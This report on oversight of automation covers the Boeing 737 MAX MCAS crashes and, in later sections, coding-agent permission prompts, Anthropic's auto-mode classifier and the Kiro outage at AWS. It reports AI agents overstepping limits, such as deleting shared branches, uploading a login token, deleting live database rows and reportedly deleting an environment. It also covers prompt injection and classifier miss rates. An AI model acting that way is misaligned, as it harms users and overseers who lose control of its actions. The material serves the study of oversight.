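Some of the delay was reasonable. A regulator needs a test that manufacturers can apply and gives consistent results, and the review had warned that careless changes could damage an already very safe system. Still, 32 years passed between the task force's request for better methods and a US rule that dealt with design-induced error in general. The workload rule remains in force alongside it. New rules apply mainly to new designs, and a manufacturer that modifies an existing design can often follow older standards, which became important with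 the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Flying with one pilot

Regulators have since returned to the question they faced in 1981, whether airliners can fly safely with one fewer crew member. In 2021, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, began a project on minimum airliner crew size that studied two ideas. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly the whole trip.

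Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) had to meet a level of safety "at least equivalent to current multi-crew operations". *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) appeared in June 2025. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equivalent safety with today's cockpits, and it did not recommend either kind of operation.

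The risks included the lone pilot's workload, fatigue and sudden illness, and errors no colleague would be there to catch. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that before EASA reconsiders single-pilot operations, it wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

Pilots' groups welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association said the idea had stalled for now, FLYER reported. In a paper for ICAO, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level, and argued that automation can make two pilots safer but can't replace one of them. That is a stronger claim than EASA's, which concerned present cockpits and the limits of its own research. Airbus was expected to continue its development work, according to AFM.aero's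 *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

EASA's decision is easier to defend than a refusal to remove the flight engineer would have been. In 1981 two-pilot jets already had a long record in airline service, whereas no large airliner has a comparable record with one pilot. The second pilot's job also differs from the flight engineer's. The task force found 84 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated in flight on US airlines, none of which had led to a fatal accident, and it relied on the remaining crew to take over. A lone pilot has nobody to take over or to call out a wrong mode. Even in cruise, one pilot may not be enough. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected in cruise, and two pilots did not work out what was happening.

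## Relying on an existing emergency drill: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 crews have a drill for a *runaway stabilizer*, a tailplane that keeps moving when it shouldn't. The pilots hold the control column firmly and switch off the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on. They then flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the tailplane's electric motor, and trim the aircraft with a hand wheel. When Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS to the 737 MAX, it relied on this drill as the safeguard. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on two flights less than five months apart, and 346 people died.

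### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the tailplane.

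Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) gave two reasons for MCAS in its 2019 report on the first crash. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It took the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down, then moved it back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, a pilot who corrected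 the trim in the normal way therefore also triggered the next activation.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the company decided to use it at low speeds too, with a limit of 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so the change lengthened a full activation from about two seconds to about nine.

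### Boeing's safety argument

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification depended on three premises about pilots:

1. **They would recognise the problem.** They would see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier or notice the change in flight path.
2. **They would respond in time.** They would pull back on the column, then promptly use electric trim to remove the force.
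3. **They would use the drill if necessary.** If the nose-down movement continued, they would identify a runaway stabilizer and cut off the motor.

The time allowed was about four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. In that time MCAS would move the tailplane about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily counter with the column. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would return the aircraft to trim each time.

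Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. But the "major" rating, which rested on an optimistic view of the pilots, also meant Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses, one that traces the effects of each component's failure and one that works backwards from a hazard to its causes. The KNKT thought the first could have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

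It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the enlarged version of MCAS. The NTSB said that pilots reassessed the hazard in a moving simulator after the March 2016 change and kept the rating. The KNKT found that the simulations had gone to 0.6 degrees but never to 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Boeing added the low-speed settings (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

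### Three flights with the same fault

Three crews met this fault between October 2018 and March 2019, two of them on the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Left sensor's excess over the right | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| Cutout switches | Used after several activations | Not used | Used after two activations |
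| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed, 189 deaths | Crashed, 157 deaths |

The crew of Flight 043 showed that the drill could work. Soon after take-off from Denpasar, the captain saw that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain decided this was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When he later switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

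The next crew learned little from this precursor. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements but did not mention the stall warning or the cutout switches. He did write in his electronic safety report that the trim had run the wrong way, but he filed it outside office hours, and Lion Air's safety department did not process it until the next day. A duty manager who received the same account thought it described a routine technical problem.

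### Recognising the fault

In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the tailplane directly. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the wheel turn and the nose drop, with no other alarms to distract them. The tests did not include the sensor failure that would make MCAS activate in service.

On all three flights the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and each disagreement triggered its own alert. These warnings began while the flaps were still extended, and MCAS works only when they are retracted. By the time MCAS moved the tailplane, the crews were already dealing with what looked like an instrument failure or a stall.

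The captain of Flight 610 asked for the drill for unreliable airspeed, a reasonable choice given what he could see. The first officer did not know its memory steps and took about four minutes to find the checklist. They could not have completed much of it anyway, because one step requires the aircraft to be stable and in trim before the pilots compare their airspeed indicators. The threshold for unreliable airspeed in that step is a difference of more than 20 knots, and theirs differed by about 15.

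MCAS also didn't behave much like the fault the drill was named after. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches and started again a few seconds later. Even the captain of Flight 043, who used the right drill, blamed the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the tailplane automatically.

The manuals for both Lion Air crews did not mention MCAS, so the crews had no way to know about it. Boeing had removed a description of MCAS from a draft manual in early 2016, at about the time it was making the system more powerful. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped the crews find the source of the trouble, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air's aircraft did not have.

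The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It compared the crews' difficulty to that of the Flight 447 pilots, who also had a suitable drill but no clear cue to use it.

### Responding in four seconds

Pilots reacted quickly, but not in the way Boeing's argument required. When MCAS first activated on Flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, but he did not use electric trim until MCAS had moved the tailplane for ten seconds. The second time MCAS activated, he took eight seconds to use the trim. The KNKT considered the delay understandable, because he was reacting to a heavy column and had already countered it by pulling.

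Boeing's judgement that repeated activations were no worse than one depended on pilots fully correcting each one. The captain of Flight 610 mostly did so, and kept control through a long series of activations. He then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. The next activation moved the trim indicator from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations lowered it more. The force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms), and the aircraft was still descending.

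The four-second figure had a weak basis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced it to guidance for test pilots, who must wait for a set time before they correct a deliberate malfunction. The three-second part dated back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had come to treat the waiting time as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would react, even though airline pilots don't know that a failure is coming.

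The panel found no studies that supported the guidance and several that contradicted it. In one NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even those they expected. Some private pilots in FAA studies took minutes. These studies covered other malfunctions, so they don't give a correct response time for MCAS, but they show that a single response time for every malfunction is hard to defend.

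Boeing also had its own warning. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The session took place about four years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. One slow response doesn't establish an average, but this pilot was more skilled than most and was working in a simulator, so the session should have prompted Boeing to test its assumption about response times on ordinary crews.

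### Trimming by hand

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 came much closer to following the drill. The captain only partly corrected the first activation. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them.

This stopped MCAS but left the tailplane pointing the nose down, and the electric motor could no longer move it back. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column, and the remaining way to restore the trim was to turn the wheel by hand. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The engines were still at take-off power, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes, so the speed was building.

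About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up movements by electric trim, which suggests the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the nose went down.

A pilot could therefore carry out the drill's most important step and still be in serious danger. At Nagoya in 1994, switching off the autopilot had likewise stopped the tailplane without returning it to a safe position. The order of the steps matters, because a 737 pilot who restores the trim electrically before using the cutout switches has much less trimming left to do by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the drill needed to emphasize this order more.

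Neither testing nor training had prepared anyone for the force needed to turn the trim wheel. The panel tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that its wheel did not reproduce the loads on a real one. The MAX training course covered runaway stabilizers but did not specifically teach pilots that the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases.

### Assessing the changes one at a time

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as a modification of the same design. Under the changed product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changes, and any areas they affect, meet the applicable standards, but does not have to reassess the rest. This saves a lot of work on parts with long safety records. Boeing argued that keeping the cockpit familiar would also avoid confusing experienced 737 pilots.

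The review left out the angle-of-attack sensors because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, even though their readings affected MCAS. A false reading on the previous 737 triggered the stick shaker and made some instruments disagree, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had carried over the old assumptions about how crews would handle a bad sensor without formally validating them, and that MCAS had made those assumptions invalid.

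One of Boeing's analyses covered sensor failures, but only the worst combination, with one sensor dead and the other giving wrong readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis left out the simpler case of one wrong sensor, which occurred on all three flights.

The FAA's 2013 rule on design-induced error might have caught some of this. But Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule, and nobody assessed it against the rule. The FAA also asked whether the many small differences between the MAX and its predecessor might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that earlier projects had set no precedent for adding up the differences and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016, although its own 1996 review had warned about this kind of appeal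 to precedent.

The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule as written. This makes the failure more worrying, because stricter compliance would not have prevented it. The panel recommended that reviewers start from the whole aircraft, including its crew, and examine the unchanged parts that affect the change.

### What delegation contributed

The FAA allows Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Regulators around the world delegate work like this because manufacturers have far more specialists. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, 24 of them engineers.

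On the MAX, the FAA first delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans and later delegated more. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. The documents described MCAS in scattered pieces, and some were never updated to cover its low-speed role. FAA staff would not have learned from them which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tailplane. The FAA board that set the training requirements did not fully understand MCAS either.

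The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved. It blamed the FAA's limited awareness of MCAS and found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the regulator. It believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The House Transportation Committee was harsher, attributing the crashes to Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and to grossly inadequate oversight by the FAA.

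Delegation probably made the weak safety argument harder to catch, but didn't create it. The assumption about pilots' reactions was consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer working alone might well have accepted it. The stronger case against delegation is that an outsider who knew about the single sensor and the larger tailplane movement would have had more reason to ask questions.

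### Maintenance, training and the crews

Flight 610 should not have taken off with that sensor. A Florida repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The FAA later revoked the company's repair certificate. An engineer in Denpasar fitted the sensor the day before the accident and said it had passed the installation test, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he offered as evidence came from a different aircraft. When investigators repeated the test with a deliberately misaligned sensor, it detected the error.

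The crew of Flight 610 also made mistakes. The first officer's training records showed difficulty handling the aircraft and choosing checklists, and extra briefings had not solved either problem. The pilots did not discuss the aircraft's recent faults before departure or declare an emergency. Controllers gave them eight heading changes while they struggled with the controls. Pilots in the KNKT's simulator reconstruction of the flight said these radio calls added greatly to their workload.

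The dispute over Flight 302 was sharper. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reported that Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), US authorities objected that the final report did not sufficiently consider the crew's performance. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. It called the complaint about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

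These objections are partly right. Better maintenance would have prevented the Lion Air crash, and a crew that retrimmed fully and reduced power would have had a much better chance on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. But a safety assessment is supposed to show that an aircraft can survive a failed sensor, whether a careless repair or a bird caused the failure. In its assessment, Boeing relied on ordinary crews to keep the aircraft safe after such a failure. One of the three crews managed this, with help from a third pilot and a briefing about the replaced sensor. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the response was not dependable.

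Before the second crash, Boeing sent out information about MCAS and a reminder of the drill. This weakens the argument that secrecy alone caused the accidents, but it also shows that these steps did not make the drill sufficient.

### Changes after the accidents

The first official response reinforced the existing procedure. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the fault to the flight manual. Under the order, pilots were to use the runaway-stabilizer drill and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

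There was already some evidence that such orders could fail. After a Helios Airways 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a certain warning horn sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recounts that the horn later sounded on a US airliner with an FAA inspector in the cockpit, and that the crew did not put on their masks.

The redesign addressed three faults that the FAA identified in its review of the MAX:

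- **Reliance on one sensor.** MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree significantly.
- **Repeated activation.** It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- **Too much authority.** It can no longer move the tailplane further than a pilot can counter with the column alone.

The FAA also required simulator training and a revised drill, in which pilots use electric trim to reduce the force on the column before they use the cutout switches. It allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. These changes are much stronger than the 2018 order because a single bad sensor should no longer trigger MCAS, so safety depends much less on the drill.

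Redesigning the aircraft did not change the method used to approve the original. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, most of them about aircraft in general. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The recheck was to account for every alert that might sound at the same time. The NTSB also asked for displays that show a crew which action matters most, and for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilot response. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already recommended better methods.

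In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Safety assessments of significant design changes must also consider realistic pilot response times. Under the law, new airliners would need an alerting system that helps pilots prioritise after December 2022. Congress later exempted the versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing improved their sensors and stall warnings.

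In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on system safety assessments, parts of which dated from the 1970s. The new rule is stricter about single failures and hidden faults, but it includes no figure for how many seconds a pilot needs to respond. That is probably sensible, since the time depends on the fault and on what else is happening in the cockpit. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence for the response time it assumes, and on the FAA's willingness to challenge that assumption.

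## Asking a person to approve each action: coding agents

Boeing assumed that ordinary pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and respond within seconds, but did not test this with ordinary crews. Developers of coding agents have similarly assumed that a user who sees a permission prompt will read the proposed action and refuse it if it is dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested this on more than a thousand people, and most approved a dangerous command.

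### From a few prompts to hundreds

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Suppose a programmer asked it to correct a date format. The agent might request permission to edit one file and then to run the tests. The programmer would know the file and expect both requests, so a third request, to delete a folder, would stand out.

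On a large task, an agent may make hundreds of requests, many for commands that the programmer did not choose and may not recognise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median stretch lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People start long tasks partly so that they can do something else, and every request interrupts them. After enough harmless requests, they pay less attention to each one, which is known as *approval fatigue*. An approval looks the same whether or not the person read the command, so the procedure can fail without anyone noticing.

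Many users have also deliberately reduced the number of approval prompts they see. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

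Anthropic could draw on an internal log of earlier incidents, which it describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager", meaning that the agent went beyond what the user wanted while trying to finish the job.

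### The August 2026 study

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor had recruited to do coding. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

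The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model used to decide whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

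The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused only about 5 per cent of the commands it allowed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. Using both checks together would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

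### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers may have done worse than working programmers would, because they had no code of their own to lose and someone paid to complete a session may treat every prompt as part of the exercise. But the test was easier than real work in other ways. The command was clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous request in real work often looks like a reasonable next step, and the testers knew they were being assessed.

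The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. But if people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects a change in who was still being tested by then.

Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This would be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most probably are. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more critically. But a plan also gives them more reasons to say no than a routine command does, because they may simply prefer a different approach.

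Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each one contained. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions using the classifier. However, users had mostly chosen their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. The comparison also excludes sessions that weren't flagged, so it doesn't show the rate of harm in ordinary use.

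The company stands to gain from these results. It published them in an article announcing that "auto mode", which uses the classifier in place of most prompts, would become the default on its main individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In the August article, it also advertised that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes.

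Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, was persuaded that auto mode is better than asking for constant approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. That seems the right reaction, because a gap as wide as 13.6 to 89 per cent would probably remain in a more realistic test, but could easily be smaller.

### What happens to 200 dangerous requests

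Suppose that agents make 200 dangerous requests. The number that pass is 200 × (1 − the share caught).

| Reviewer | Share caught | Requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 166 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 173 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 190 |
| Classifier in the August study | 89% | 22 |

The classifier lets through about an eighth as many dangerous requests as the testers do, but any of the 22 it lets through could still do serious harm, such as wiping a company's database. The example also assumes that the number of dangerous requests stays the same. People who see fewer prompts may give agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which could lead to more of them. If agents under the classifier made about eight times as many dangerous requests, its advantage would disappear. Some increase seems plausible, though one that large seems unlikely.

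### How the classifier decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. It also keeps a user's narrow permission rules but suspends the ones that would allow almost any command. As Anthropic describes it, the remaining actions go through up to three steps:

1. A quick check answers only yes or no, and blocks if in doubt.
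2. If the quick check flags an action, the same model reasons about it at more length and may clear it.
3. If the action is still blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to the user.

The classifier is given what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations because they might mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It left out the files and web pages because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called *prompt injection*. A separate filter looks for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

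Anthropic's results from March 2026 show what the second step costs:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from staff's ordinary work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. One safety argument for accepting this trade-off is that people stop using protections that interrupt them too often. Air Inter had rejected ground-proximity alarms for that reason before the Strasbourg crash.

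The most worrying figure is the 17 per cent miss rate, about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. But agents had really attempted these actions, so they may be a better guide to everyday risk than the obvious dangers in the August study. At a miss rate of 17 per cent, 34 of the 200 requests in the example would pass, not 22. Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, so its current miss rate may differ.

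In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. An attentive user would know immediately what they had meant, which is probably the best reason to keep asking people about some actions. Anthropic conceded in March that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

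### Outside tests of the classifier

Two outside groups have tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier and never saw the rest. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and it also fell on the attacks Anthropic had not seen.

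The second group, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, so the test can't show much about what auto mode adds.

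Willison described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes instructions for running its tests, and one of the steps installs a second package that steals data. The install command looks ordinary. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limit works even if no person or classifier recognises the danger, much as the redesigned MCAS can no longer move the tailplane further than a pilot can counter. But people have to set the limit correctly, and in several hacking tests in 2026 they did not.

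### Watching the agent instead of approving each step

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from beginners. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

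This is plausible but generous. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in about 91 per cent of turns, and The Decoder, summarising the same data, wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). These reasons suggest that people are following the work, but not that they would catch a dangerous command. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

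Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, because the product at first required everyone to approve each action.

If people stop checking individual actions, they need to be good at checking results. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they are. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

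Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but their extra checking was often of the wrong kind. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

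A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the cockpit experiments in which people with other work to do stopped checking reliable automation.

Programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed 57 per cent of the defects, against 17 per cent for beginners, though there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This counts against the optimistic reading of Anthropic's data, because practice with an agent seems to make people trust it with more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But Dissanayake and colleagues used small tasks with planted defects, and participants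 fixed between 8 and 75 per cent of them, depending on the task. Programmers working on code they know well might do considerably better.

### Redesigning human review or automating it

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign oversight around the limits of human attention. Some of their proposals would give people fewer and better decisions to make. An agent could finish a meaningful unit of work and present all its changes together, or reviewers could write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also propose that employers check on reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output, and give a break, different work or more training to anyone who misses them. Reviewers would regularly do the task without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

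They also worry about a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed output over work that invites scrutiny. The concern is reasonable, but they have not measured the effect.

Anthropic would rather automate most approvals. In February it argued against laws that require a person to approve every action, because such laws would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It thought regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

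The two sides agree that the usual stream of prompts works badly. Their approaches also overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without permission in their list, and Anthropic's system returns to the user after repeated blocks. They differ mainly on what people should do when the system isn't asking them for a decision. Mitchell and colleagues, like Bainbridge, would expect a user who rarely sees a decision to be badly prepared when the system eventually passes on a hard one.

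On present evidence, automating routine approvals is the better choice for most users. Anthropic has compared its classifier with people doing the same job, and it can retest the classifier after each change to it. But the people in that comparison were using the old prompts. Nobody has compared a classifier with batch review, or with reviewers who know that some errors are planted. The August study was a planted-error test, and a company could run the same test on its own staff.

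Redesigned review has drawbacks too. Measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and users may dislike tools that make them think harder. If planted errors became common, people might learn to look for the planted ones.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Singh and Passi, who also worked on the paper with Mitchell, studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. They concluded that overseers need to know the system's limits, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small mistake spreads. Being able to pause an agent is little use to someone who can't tell when to do it. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight, because users otherwise take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The same argument applies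 to auto mode, since a user who never saw a command can hardly be said to have approved it.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed after engineers used Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same access. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

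Amazon rejected much of this. In a statement that Engadget printed in full, it blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role. The engineer had broader access than expected, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

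In both accounts, the access was too broad. If the Financial Times is right about the rest, the procedure carried over from older tools was to give a tool the same access as its operator, which assumes that the operator chooses each step. Excess access is probably more dangerous when an agent has it than when an engineer does. An engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand, as Amazon points out, but an agent can choose deletion as a step towards some other goal, possibly before any person has thought about it.

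The incident is weak evidence about approval fatigue, because neither account describes anyone clicking through a prompt. Amazon's response is more informative. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, the kind of check that had reportedly been missing. A second reviewer can get tired too, but reviewing access should involve far fewer decisions than approving every command.

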